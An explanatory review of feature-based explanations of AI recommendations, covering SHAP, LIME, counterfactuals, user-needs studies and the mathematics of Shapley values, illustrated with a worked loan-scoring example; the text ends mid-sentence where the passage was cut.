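# What users need from explanations of AI recommendations, and whether feature-based explanations provide it

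## What a feature-based explanation is

A feature-based explanation explains one output of an AI system by identifying the inputs that mattered. Researchers call the inputs features, and examples include an applicant's income, a word in an email, and a region of an X-ray. The explanation may list low income and high debt when a bank's model recommends refusing a loan, or sneezing and headache when a hospital's model suggests flu. The format comes from explainable AI, a field that tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people. Many of the most accurate models combine their inputs using millions of learned numbers, and a loan officer could not understand a recommendation by reading them.

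Feature-based explanations are common in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms already used AI. Stephenson Harwood's *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI*, a law firm's summary of the survey, reports that 81% of the respondents that used AI also used some method of explanation. The two most popular methods were feature-based: a general ranking of the features, and the Shapley method, which gives each feature a share of the result.

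### The forms a user meets

The most explicit form of feature-based explanation is feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to the output. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) lists LIME, SHAP, GradCAM and Integrated Gradients as popular algorithms for this. With text and images, the user often sees colour instead of numbers, such as a paragraph with its influential words highlighted or a photograph with everything but the influential regions greyed out.

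A list of principal reasons gives the main reasons for a decision without numbers. American credit law requires lenders to send such lists to people they turn down. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes wording from the official sample form, such as "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". A notice normally gives no more than four reasons. Counterfactual explanations state which changes to the inputs would have changed the output. The paper calls both types "feature-highlighting explanations" because they show the person a few features and withhold the rest.

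Example-based explanations, unlike feature-based ones, show the user similar cases from the data, with the model's prediction for each and often the true outcome. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) sorts explanation types by the question a user might ask. Attribution answers "why?" and "why not?", a counterfactual answers "how to?" (what would have to change to get a different result), and examples answer "what else?" (which other cases had the same result).

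### One refused loan

Suppose a lender's model computes a score from three features, with money in thousands:

score = income − 2 × debt + 3 × years employed

The pass mark is 50. An applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 8 and 2 years of employment scores 40 − 16 + 6 = 30, so the model recommends refusal. Real credit models are far more complicated, but anyone can check an explanation of this one against its formula.

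To attribute the result to the three features, we need a baseline, which is a case or population to compare the applicant with. An income of 40 is low or high only relative to other incomes. Here the baseline is the average applicant, who has an income of 50, a debt of 5 and 5 years of employment, and therefore a score of 55.

| Feature | Applicant | Average | Difference | Weight in the formula | Contribution |
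|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 50 | −10 | 1 | −10 |
| Debt | 8 | 5 | +3 | −2 | −6 |
| Years employed | 2 | 5 | −3 | 3 | −9 |
| Score | 30 | 55 | | | −25 |

The contributions sum to −25, the gap between the applicant's score of 30 and the average score. The applicant probably cares about the 20-point gap between their score and the pass mark, but the contributions do not describe that gap because the attribution does not use the pass mark. A different baseline would have produced different contributions for the same model and applicant.

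### How SHAP and LIME produce the scores

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the output among the features. It starts from the average prediction, the best guess about an applicant you know nothing about, then adds the features one at a time and records how far each one moves the expected prediction. For the loan, the prediction starts at 55. It falls to 45 when the income of 40 is included, to 39 with the debt, and to 30 with the years employed.

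The order makes no difference in the loan model, but it does in most models. If a model awarded a bonus only to applicants who had both a high income and a long employment record, whichever of the two features came second would be credited with the whole bonus. SHAP therefore averages how much each feature moves the prediction over all possible orders. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint payoff among players. Three features have six possible orders, but thirty have more than 10³², so in practice the software approximates the average. Lundberg and Lee show that a linear model with independent features needs no averaging over orders, because each contribution is the feature's weight times the feature's distance from its average, as calculated in the table.

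LIME takes another route. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave up on describing the whole model and set out to describe how it behaves close to one case. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make many variants of the case, for instance by deleting random words from a text or greying out random patches of an image.
2. Run the model on each variant and record the output.
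3. Give more weight to the variants that most resemble the original.
4. Fit a simple linear model, with only a handful of features, to those outputs. Its weights are the explanation.

The method only requires running the model repeatedly, so it can be used without knowing how the model works inside. With 5,000 variants, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a large random forest (a model that pools the votes of many decision trees) in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from an image-recognition network took about ten minutes.

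If LIME varied the three loan figures directly, it would recover the formula's weights of 1, −2 and 3. Years employed would then have the largest number, whereas income has the largest number in the table. Both are correct, because a weight measures how much one more unit of a feature would move the score near this case, while a SHAP contribution measures how far this applicant's value has moved the score from the average. A user who sees only a bar chart headed "importance" can't tell which of the two it plots.

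Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two ways LIME can fail. If a model is highly nonlinear even close to the case being explained, there may be no linear model that describes it well. LIME can also fail when the chosen features can't represent what the model responds to. For example, a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to the tint of the whole picture, which no selection of patches can show.

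### Counterfactuals

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes counterfactuals as a way to give people reasons for a decision without describing the inside of the model. In its example, a lender refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant with an income of £45,000. In general, a counterfactual explanation gives the values that certain variables had and other values that would have led to a different result, with everything else held constant.

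For the applicant with a score of 30, one counterfactual is an income of 60, since 60 − 16 + 6 = 50. Another is an income of 46 together with a debt of 1, since 46 − 2 + 6 = 50. Both are true, as are many others. Reducing debt alone would not be enough, because clearing it completely would add only 16 points. Wachter and colleagues treat the smallest change that alters the result as the ideal, but add that several different counterfactuals will often help a person more than one, because some variables are much easier to change than others.

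Reading an attribution as advice can mislead applicants, because a feature that contributed little to the decision may still be a useful one to change. In the loan example, debt made the smallest contribution of the three features, yet paying it down supplies 14 of the 20 missing points in the second counterfactual. Barocas and colleagues distinguish principal reasons from counterfactuals by their purpose. Principal reasons justify a decision by telling people which factors weighed most against them, while counterfactuals guide their next attempt.

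### The decision-maker and the decision subject

Two people might want an explanation of the loan recommendation. The loan officer, who receives the recommendation and decides, is the decision-maker. The applicant, whom the decision is about, is the decision subject. In medicine, these are usually the doctor and the patient.

The decision-maker has to choose whether to act on the recommendation. In Ribeiro and colleagues' flu example, this person is a doctor, who sees that sneezing and headache counted towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counted against it, and compares this with what she knows about medicine and the patient. Wachter and colleagues start from the decision subject, who needs to understand why the decision was made, have grounds for contesting it, and learn what would bring a better result in future. An explanation can meet the needs of one of these people without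 meeting those of the other. For example, the contribution of −9 for years employed may help an officer spot a mistake in the file, but the applicant can't act on it except by waiting.

### Reliance and synergy

Over-reliance means following an incorrect recommendation. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an incorrect AI diagnosis without checking whether it matches the patient's symptoms. Under-reliance is the opposite failure, rejecting a correct recommendation.

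Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Suppose the loan officer has two files, each with a recommendation to refuse. In the first, the recorded income of 40 is out of date, and a recent payslip shows 62, which would raise the score to 52. In the second, the figures are accurate. The officer relies on the AI appropriately if she overrides the first recommendation and follows the second. If she treats both files alike, she gets one wrong, however much or little she trusts the system.

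Appropriate reliance is harder to measure than to define. Most experiments ask people for their own answer, show them the AI's, and let them revise. Researchers can then count how often people switch, but *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that such measures don't show whether the reliance was appropriate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found no agreed measure. Much of the disagreement concerns people who had the right answer before they saw that the AI agreed. Ten of the studies use an approach that counts this as appropriate reliance. Another ten use an approach that excludes such cases, on the grounds that agreement from the start doesn't show that the person can tell good advice from bad. Results from the two groups are not directly comparable.

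Synergy is a stricter standard, which requires the person and the AI together to do better than either does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, illustrate it with an experiment on classifying pictures of birds, in which the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and people with the AI 90%. In an experiment with the same design on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. The AI's help raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, which Vaccaro and colleagues call augmentation, but the AI alone was still more accurate. They suggest the results differed because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it.

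Synergy seems to be the exception. In the 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two partners, by 0.23 standard deviations. The newer Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI and found the same pattern, with a shortfall of 0.35, although people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53. AI agents did the searching and data extraction for this analysis, with only small human checks, so its exact figures deserve some caution.

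### Faithful, convincing and self-reported explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish this from plausibility, which is whether people find the explanation convincing. They worry about a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds right but does not describe how the model reached it. The judge then has a false belief about the grounds for a decision with legal consequences, and no reason to doubt it.

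An explanation can improve people's decisions without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model when punctuation was highlighted, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

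An explanation can also be useful because it reveals bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on examples not used in training. LIME showed that one of its predictions depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. These words are not good reasons for the prediction, so the explanation showed that the classifier did not deserve trust. People do not always examine explanations this closely. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes an earlier study in which participants followed AI recommendations significantly more often when they came with feature-based or example-based explanations, even if the content was random.

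Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a perfectly faithful explanation of a complex model, because anything simpler than the model loses information. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs. The loan table is a special case because its formula is linear, so the attribution can be exact.

LIME and SHAP are procedures separate from the model. They feed it inputs, collect its outputs and calculate scores from them. These scores are measurements, and like other measurements they have error. Ribeiro and colleagues thought LIME fairly robust to the randomness of its sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrated sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations that a single set of scores does not show.

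A self-report, unlike a feature-based explanation, is a statement by the model about why it gave an output or what is going on inside it. If asked, a language model that recommends refusing the loan will also write a paragraph citing the applicant's income and debt. That paragraph may be accurate, but it is more output from the same model, and no independent procedure has checked it against the computation behind the recommendation. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) scored such written explanations separately for plausibility and faithfulness and found a positive correlation, but the sample was too small to provide strong evidence. Even if the correlation were firmly established, a loan officer could not use it to determine whether the particular explanation she was reading was faithful.

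This leaves four questions open. What do people need from an explanation, and do the officer and the applicant need the same thing? How do people use explanations, and do explanations improve their decisions? What rule does a lender or a piece of software use to choose the few features it lists? Can an AI system report accurately on its own workings, or does a trustworthy account have to come from outside it?

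## What people say they need: interviews, surveys and studies of everyday explanation

Philosophers and psychologists were studying how people explain things to one another long before there were AI recommendations to explain. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from this literature because he thought most explainable AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He doubted those intuitions were reliable, since the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what a lay user will find useful.

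Miller concentrates on everyday explanations, which address why a particular event happened, such as why a bank refused a loan. He finds that people explain an event by contrasting it with something else that could have happened, select one or two causes out of many, and fit the explanation to their listener.

### Explanation by contrast

According to Miller, people who ask why an event happened are asking why it happened instead of some other event, which he calls the foil. They often leave the foil unstated. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) notes that people ask such questions when an event surprises them, so the foil is usually whatever they expected. An applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" probably means "Why did you refuse me instead of accepting me?"

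A foil makes the question easier to answer because, as *Explainable AI* (2017) points out, the explainer only has to understand the difference between the two cases, not every cause of the event.

The right answer also depends on the foil. In the comparison with the average applicant, income contributed most to the refused applicant's low score. But the applicant might instead want to know why the bank lent money to a colleague who earns the same. The colleague has a debt of 2 (the applicant has 8) and 5 years of employment (the applicant has 2), so the colleague's score is 40 − 4 + 15 = 51, just above the pass mark. Debt accounts for 12 points of the 21-point gap between them, years employed for 9, and income for none. The original attribution is still accurate, but it doesn't explain why the colleague got the loan and the applicant didn't.

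Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people think about causes by imagining alternatives. Miller describes a study in which Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they watched two balls collide and one of them then go through a gate or miss it. The participants looked along the path that ball would have taken without the collision.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive and thinks that traditional theories could accommodate the contrast anyway. This dispute matters little to someone designing an explanation, because explaining one case is simpler than explaining a whole model, whichever theory is right.

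### A few causes, chosen for the listener

Every event has a long causal history, and hardly anyone wants to hear all of it. The causes of the loan refusal include the applicant's three figures, the weights in the formula, the pass mark, the data the bank used to set them, and the employer who hired the applicant only two years ago. A friend who worked at the bank might just say, "You haven't been in your job long enough."

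Miller finds that people are adept at this kind of selection, although cognitive biases influence it. The factors he reviews include how abnormal a cause is and whether anyone could control it. Software that instead lists the features with the largest contributions would put income first for this applicant. A person looking for something abnormal might pass over income, which is only 20% below average, and pick the debt or the employment record, which are each 60% away from average. A person looking for something the applicant could control would probably pick the debt.

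The choice also depends on what the listener already believes. A loan officer with the file open can see that the debt is 8. The applicant, who paid off a credit card last month, may think it is zero and would learn more from the recorded debt than from anything else on the list.

This is why Miller treats explanation as a kind of conversation. In his example, a user asks a program that classifies insects and spiders why it labelled an image a spider and not a beetle. The program answers that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. When the user asks how it knows that there are eight, it highlights the legs in the picture. The user then asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and why it didn't choose an octopus. A printed list of features can't answer follow-up questions, although the applicant's next question ("Where did you get that figure for my debt?") may matter more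 than the list.

Miller also warns against relying on statistics. On his account, telling the applicant that most people with similar records default would not be a satisfying explanation without a reason why they default.

By these standards, feature attribution is only part of explaining. Social scientists use "attribution" to mean identifying an event's causes. In Miller's scheme, the explainer then has to select among those causes and convey them to someone.

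However, his evidence comes from people explaining things to other people. He argues that users will expect the same from machines because they assign human-like traits to them. This is plausible but needs checking against what users of AI systems say.

### The questions users ask

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM about the people who used their products. (This is Sarah Miller, not the Tim Miller who wrote the review.) The researchers prepared a "question bank" of nine question types, most of them derived from what existing explanation methods could answer. The table applies each type to the refused loan.

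| Type | Example | Feature-based method that Liao and colleagues match to it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What records did the bank use to train the model? | None |
| Output | What does a score of 30 mean for the officer's decision? | None |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong? | None |
| How | How does the model assess applications in general? | Ranking of features for the whole model |
| Why | Why did this applicant score 30? | Feature attribution, sometimes a counterfactual |
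| Why not | Why didn't the model recommend acceptance? | Counterfactual |
| What if | What would the score be with a debt of 4? | Chart of how the output changes with a feature |
| How to be that | What would have to change for the model to recommend acceptance? | Counterfactual, or the same chart |
| How to still be this | How much could the figures change without altering the recommendation? | The same chart |

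An attribution for a single case answers only one of the nine types of question, Why, but it is a popular one. Why and Why not shared a card in the interviews, which the designers often ranked as the top priority, and users of every product had asked about particular outputs. These questions usually followed a surprising result, as research on human explanation would predict.

The designers found "Why not?" questions much harder to answer than "Why?" questions. One designer, who worked on a sales inventory tool, had tried LIME, which gave boot cut as the reason an item would not sell. She wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have sold better. Another complained that highlighting the keywords behind a prediction did not explain the model's errors.

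Users also wanted reasons because these affected what they did next. A designer of a supply-chain tool described a manager who learns that a delivery will be late. If bad weather is the cause, the manager can do nothing, but a quick phone call might solve a smaller problem. Doctors using another product wanted to know how it extracted information from their clinical notes so they could write notes that worked better with it.

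One designer of a clinical tool objected to explaining the system's reasoning at all. The designer thought doctors dislike such explanations because they amount to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it". In the designer's view, doctors already know how to choose a treatment and need help with everything around that decision. Tim Miller later proposed a related approach, evaluative AI, in which the system offers evidence about several options instead of recommending one.

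The nine types seem to cover much of what users ask, but not all of it. Before seeing the cards, the designers listed as many user questions as they could. These and the questions from the rest of the interviews came to 170, and 124 of them fitted one of the types. Liao and colleagues set aside 22 of the other 46 as too specific to one product. The evidence is second-hand, since the designers were speaking for their users, and all 20 designers worked for the same company.

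Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, asked 12 art historians to think aloud for about 25 minutes while searching for images relevant to their own research, using an AI tool that finds visually similar pictures in museum collections. The researchers did not prompt them to talk about explanations. When they compared the transcripts with the question bank, the researchers had to add 11 questions.

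Many of the additions have little to do with how a model reaches its output. The art historians asked what a button did, which museum a picture came from, and how many pictures the tool could return. They often asked who had made the tool, and some asked whether it would learn from their searches. Calling all of these requests for explanation uses the word loosely, but a loan officer could have similar questions, such as whether the recorded debt is up to date, whom to call if it isn't, and whether overriding the model affects its later recommendations.

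### Practical help and technical detail

People can be curious about how a system works without needing to know. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. They chose people with varying knowledge of birds and of AI. For every question in a survey based on the question bank, most or all participants said they knew the answer or were curious to know it. When asked how much effort they would make to find out, about half said they wouldn't go far out of their way. Those who would make an effort either worked with AI or were exceptionally interested in birds.

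All 20 participants wanted information that would help them get better results from the app. They wanted to know what it was good and bad at, and several had already tried to find out by feeding it non-bird sounds or removing the location from a recording. Eight asked for a measure of the app's confidence. Participants made these requests before the researchers showed them any example explanations, so the examples can't have prompted them.

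The IBM designers were more critical of confidence scores, and one called them "stupid and hard to use". The difference may be due to the task, since a birdwatcher who sees a low score can take another photograph, while a supply-chain manager may have no such option. Tim Miller's warning about statistics does not settle whether confidence scores are useful, because a score is meant to help people decide when to check, not to answer a why-question.

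Kim and colleagues then showed the participants three real identifications, two of them wrong, with four styles of explanation:

- a heatmap colouring the regions of the photograph that mattered
- similar photographs from the training data
- a list of concepts, such as "long beak", with a number for each
- boxes linking parts of the bird to matching parts of birds in the training data, which researchers call prototypes

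Fourteen people named the prototypes as their favourite. Heatmaps divided opinion most. Some people found them intuitive, but ten thought them too coarse or uninformative. People commonly remarked that they were "just highlighting the bird". One participant asked, "Yes it's important, but why was it important?" Another wondered whether a heatmap should make the user take a different photo.

The heatmap and the list of concepts are both feature-based, but participants responded better to the list, although some disliked its numbers. The list used parts and colours, which birdwatchers look for, whereas the heatmap highlighted an area of the photograph. Participants still found concepts such as "white body" too general and suggested terms that birdwatchers use, such as "wingbars". Part of the dissatisfaction was therefore with the choice of features, and better features might have resolved it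 without a change of format.

When the participants described what they would do with explanations, 14 talked about learning to identify birds themselves and seven about deciding when to trust the app. Four wanted to give it better photographs or recordings. Three, all of whom worked with AI, wanted to send corrections to the developers. These counts are rough, since someone who did not mention a use might still have welcomed it. Kim and colleagues suspect that learning came up so often because Merlin is better at identifying birds than most of its users. An experienced loan officer might be less interested in learning from a credit model.

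The explanations were mock-ups because the researchers had no access to Merlin's models. Participants could therefore judge whether a format appealed to them, but not whether it would help them catch the app's mistakes. One participant worried that a convincing explanation for a wrong identification would teach beginners something false.

### What doctors and teachers would do with the information

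In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) asked nine doctors and five teachers to work through a scenario using a picture of a realistic interface that included an AI recommendation. In the scenario, the doctors had to choose a drug dosage and the teachers had to place students in computer science courses. The researchers catalogued 60 actions that participants said they would take and linked them to 12 categories of information.

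A feature list belongs to just one of the 12 categories, the one covering how the model's variables relate to its output. Participants most often mentioned cross-references, meaning outside sources they already trusted, such as medical papers, practice guidelines and state teaching standards. They also wanted to know who had built the system, what data it drew on, what other users had decided, and how to get help. One doctor said that a pain specialist's decision to reject the recommended drug would carry different weight from a junior doctor's. Another expected an answer to a medical question within 20 minutes.

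Outside sources let users check a recommendation independently of the model, which an attribution cannot do. If the income in the loan officer's file is out of date, even an accurate attribution will show that low income counted against the applicant, and so repeat the error. A link to the latest payslip would expose it.

Participants also wanted information they could use in conversations with other people. Doctors expected to discuss decisions with patients' relatives, and teachers with parents. The two kinds of user are connected because a doctor who has to justify a dosage needs reasons she can pass on to the patient, who may never see the system's own explanation.

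Most of the 60 actions are mental, such as comparing the recommendation with one's own knowledge. Mansi and colleagues counted 2,190 mentions of mental actions, against 270 of actions in the outside world and 200 of interactions with the system. One doctor struggled to name anything that would follow from seeing the model's variables and settled on trusting the application more. Counting this as an action sets a low bar for a useful explanation. Extra trust helps the patient only if the recommendation is right, and a list of variables could increase trust in a wrong one too. Like the Merlin users, the doctors and teachers were predicting their own behaviour, and the study did not test whether they would behave that way at work.

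### Recommendations of films, restaurants and flats

When an online service recommends a product, the same person makes the decision and lives with the result, unlike in lending, where a loan officer decides and the applicant is affected. This makes it easier for researchers to study when people bother to read an explanation.

Tran, Felfernig and colleagues (2023), in *User Needs for Explanations of Recommendations*, built three recommender systems, for restaurants, short holiday tours and flats, and tested them with 553 people. With flats, where a bad choice matters most, people tended to look at the explanation when they were dissatisfied with the recommendation. With restaurants and tours, they tended to look when they were satisfied. The stakes alone do not explain this difference, because an earlier study that Tran and colleagues cite found that people also looked when they were less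 satisfied with film recommendations, where the stakes are lower. Tran and colleagues did not find enough statistical evidence to say that the need for explanations depended on the type of product or on the user's personal characteristics. Dissatisfaction seems to lead people to read explanations in some cases but not in others.

*User Perception of Recommendation Explanation* (2023) studied what makes people satisfied with explanations of film recommendations. Users rated 15 films they had seen and wrote a sentence about each. A separate group, the peers, read these records and wrote explanations for newly recommended films. The users then returned, saw explanations from the peers and from several automatic systems, and gave their own reasons for wanting to watch a film. Users tended to be more satisfied with explanations that matched those reasons. The peers' explanations also did more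 than the automatic ones to increase users' interest in watching, although some explanations had negative effects.

The result fits the idea that people tailor explanations to the listener, but it also shows that satisfaction has little to do with faithfulness. An algorithm had selected the films from patterns in ratings, while the peers wrote from their impression of the user's taste, so a popular explanation did not have to describe what the algorithm had done. This hardly matters to someone choosing a film, who mainly wants to know whether they will enjoy it. But an applicant given reasons that matched their own expectations instead of the model's calculation could waste months fixing the wrong thing.

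### How deep a feature list goes

*Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to compare explanations without asking users what they like. Its seven-level scale grades an explanation by how much it helps a user make sense of the system. Feature lists and saliency images, which colour the influential parts of a picture, are at the low end. The paper describes both as "just clues or hints" about the model. Higher-level explanations cover how the system works, why it did one thing instead of another, and what it can get wrong. When the researchers applied the scale to recent literature, they found that many systems still gave low-level explanations.

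If the loan formula worked badly for people who had just changed careers, the three contributions in the attribution would not reveal it, and an officer reviewing such a person's file would have no warning.

However, the scale comes from cognitive theory, and a higher level does not guarantee better decisions. Users also have to be willing to read the deeper explanation. Half of the Merlin users were reluctant to look for details, and one IBM designer said doctors cared most about not having their workflow interrupted.

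### Five needs

People are better judges of what they are trying to do than of which explanation would help them do it. They may ask for a list of features because it is the only format they have seen, and they can like an explanation without making better decisions with it. This is a serious limitation of interviews and surveys as evidence. It makes the purposes people describe a safer standard than the formats they prefer, and five purposes stand out:

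1. Judging whether this recommendation is right. This need belongs to the decision-maker, and an explanation meets it if it leads to appropriate reliance.
2. Knowing why this and not the alternative. Decision-makers and decision subjects share this need but often have different alternatives in mind. The officer may be comparing the application with similar ones she has approved, and the applicant with a colleague's.
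3. Knowing what to do next. Both have this need too. The officer might have to request a payslip, while the applicant has to know which figures to improve and by how much.
4. Learning the task or giving the system better input. This is mainly a need of decision-makers, such as the birdwatchers who wanted to identify birds unaided and the doctors who wanted to adapt their notes.
5. Contesting a decision. This need belongs to the decision subject, who has to know the grounds for the decision, the data behind it, and where to send a complaint.

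The evidence for the first four needs comes largely from decision-makers or from designers speaking for them. Support for the fifth is more indirect. Wachter and colleagues argued for it on the decision subject's behalf. The art historians' questions about who was responsible for their tool also hint at it, as does the doctors' and teachers' demand for a way to get errors corrected. None of these studies included interviews with applicants after a refusal or with patients about an AI-assisted diagnosis, and such people could well have needs that are missing from the list.

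## What the mathematics of feature attribution can and cannot tell a user

A loan officer may want to know why a model recommended refusing a loan, while the applicant may want to know what to change. Both may receive the same three feature attribution scores. Whether these scores can help either of them is partly a mathematical question, because a formula produces the scores and researchers can prove what does and does not follow from them. Most of this research concerns the Shapley value, the basis of SHAP.

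### The formula and the case for it

Let n be the number of features, and let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is how far the output moves when i joins the features already in S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before i. With three features, for example, each comes first in a third of the orders, so the effect of adding it to an empty set has a weight of 1/3.

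The main argument for using this formula is that it follows from a few rules, called axioms:

- Efficiency: the contributions sum to the gap between the output and the baseline output.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same contribution.
- Dummy: a feature that never adds anything gets zero.
- Additivity: if two models' outputs are added together, so are each feature's contributions.

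Only the Shapley value satisfies all four. Lundberg and Lee built their case for SHAP on a similar list that includes consistency, which requires that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every set as before, the contribution assigned to that feature must not fall. They concluded that additive methods not based on Shapley values violate either consistency or the requirement to sum correctly. LIME with its usual settings is one such method. These properties are a better reason for choosing a method than habit or the look of its charts, because a bank can decide whether it wants each one before it sees any results.

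Lundberg and Lee claimed that their uniqueness result did not need symmetry as a separate axiom, but *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from the University of Amsterdam, gives a counterexample. The result holds when symmetry is restored as an axiom.

Additivity raises a more serious doubt. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) quotes a game theory textbook that describes it as "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms. Without additivity, other rules would satisfy the remaining axioms, such as giving an equal share to every feature that isn't a dummy. Additivity gives sensible results for a model that is itself a sum, like the loan formula, but it is harder to justify when features interact.

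### Features that only work together

Suppose a model outputs 100 if features A and B are both present, and 0 otherwise. If the features are added one at a time, the first adds nothing and the second adds 100. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each feature 50, but removing either one lowers the output from 100 to 0.

Two other models give the same attribution:

| Output | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Loss if A alone is removed |
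|---|---|---|---|
| 50 for each feature present | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 only if both are present | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 100 if at least one is present | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Someone who reads "A: 50" as the amount that depends on A is right only about the first model. Changing the contributions wouldn't fix this, because they must sum to 100, while the losses from removing each feature separately sum to 200 in the second model and 0 in the third.

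Kumar and colleagues give a more general case, a model that multiplies its features together. If the features are independent and average zero, each gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. With two features valued at 10 and 2, the output is 20 and each feature gets 10. But raising the 10 by one adds 2 to the output, while raising the 2 by one adds 10.

### What it means to leave a feature out

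The formula needs the model's output when some features are unknown, but most models can't run with blanks, so the software has to fill them in. There are two main ways to do this. The interventional approach draws the missing values from the baseline population, regardless of the known ones. The conditional approach draws them only from people who match the applicant on the known features.

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show how much this matters with a model that recommends movers for a removals company. It recommends every man and no woman, and ignores how well people lift. For a man who lifts well, the interventional approach attributes the whole contribution of 0.10 to his sex. The conditional approach attributes 0.05 to his sex and 0.05 to his lifting, because every good lifter in the example's population is a man, so knowing that someone lifts well reveals his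 sex. An auditor who saw the second result could easily miss that the model discriminates by sex alone.

Kumar and colleagues point out that crediting a feature for what it reveals about other characteristics can be useful, as when a lender's model relies on a proxy for race. They call the choice between the interventional and conditional approaches a catch-22. The interventional approach runs the model on combinations that may never occur, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment, so the explanation depends on the model's predictions for unrealistic cases. The conditional approach requires extra modelling of how the features are related, and its results change when two features carry the same information.

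Duplicating a feature can change the contributions without changing the model's outputs. Suppose that, for the earlier model that needs both A and B, the file records B in two columns, as it might record a debt in pounds and again in euros, so that knowing one column means knowing the other. A now completes the pair in the four of six orders where it doesn't come first, so its contribution rises from 50 to about 67. The two copies of B get about 17 each, or 33 together.

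The uniqueness theorem guarantees a single answer only after someone has decided what it means to leave out a feature. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) makes this point.

### A change of baseline

Even in the loan example, where the features don't interact, the attribution depends on who the applicant is compared with. Suppose the bank replaces the average applicant with people who only just pass, whose average income is 45, debt 6 and employment record 6 years. Their average score is 45 − 12 + 18 = 51.

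| Feature | Applicant | Borderline applicants | Contribution against the average | Contribution against borderline applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 45 | −10 | −5 |
| Debt | 8 | 6 | −6 | −4 |
| Years employed | 2 | 6 | −9 | −12 |
| Total | | | −25 | −21 |

The leading reason changes from income to years employed, although the model and the applicant are the same. Both columns are correct. The first explains why this applicant scored worse than most people who apply, and the second explains why they scored worse than people who barely succeed.

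Merrick and Taly found a similar shift in a model trained on data from the lender Lending Club. The model gave a high-income borrower a default risk of 0.28, high enough for refusal. Credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had a contribution of 0.00 when the borrower was compared with all applications, but contributions of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when the comparison was with accepted applications. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest contribution both times, but someone who saw only the first attribution would have thought that income played no part.

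Comparing a prediction with a whole group can also hide large effects that cancel out. In a model of hourly bike rentals, the hour of the day contributed only 3 rentals on average to one prediction. When Merrick and Taly compared that prediction with other cases one at a time, the hour had the largest contribution in over 60% of comparisons. The average was small because the hour pushed the prediction up relative to some cases and down relative to others.

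They recommend letting the person who asks for the explanation choose the comparison. A student with a B+ would probably want their work compared with A− work, the next grade up, rather than with every submission. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) also starts from the contrast the person has in mind. This agrees with Miller's finding that people explain events by contrasting them with an alternative, or foil. A lender is not entirely free to choose the comparison group, however, because credit law also bears on that choice.

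### What does not follow from an attribution

Many users want to know what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of attributions cannot be relied on to answer this. The class covers methods with two properties:

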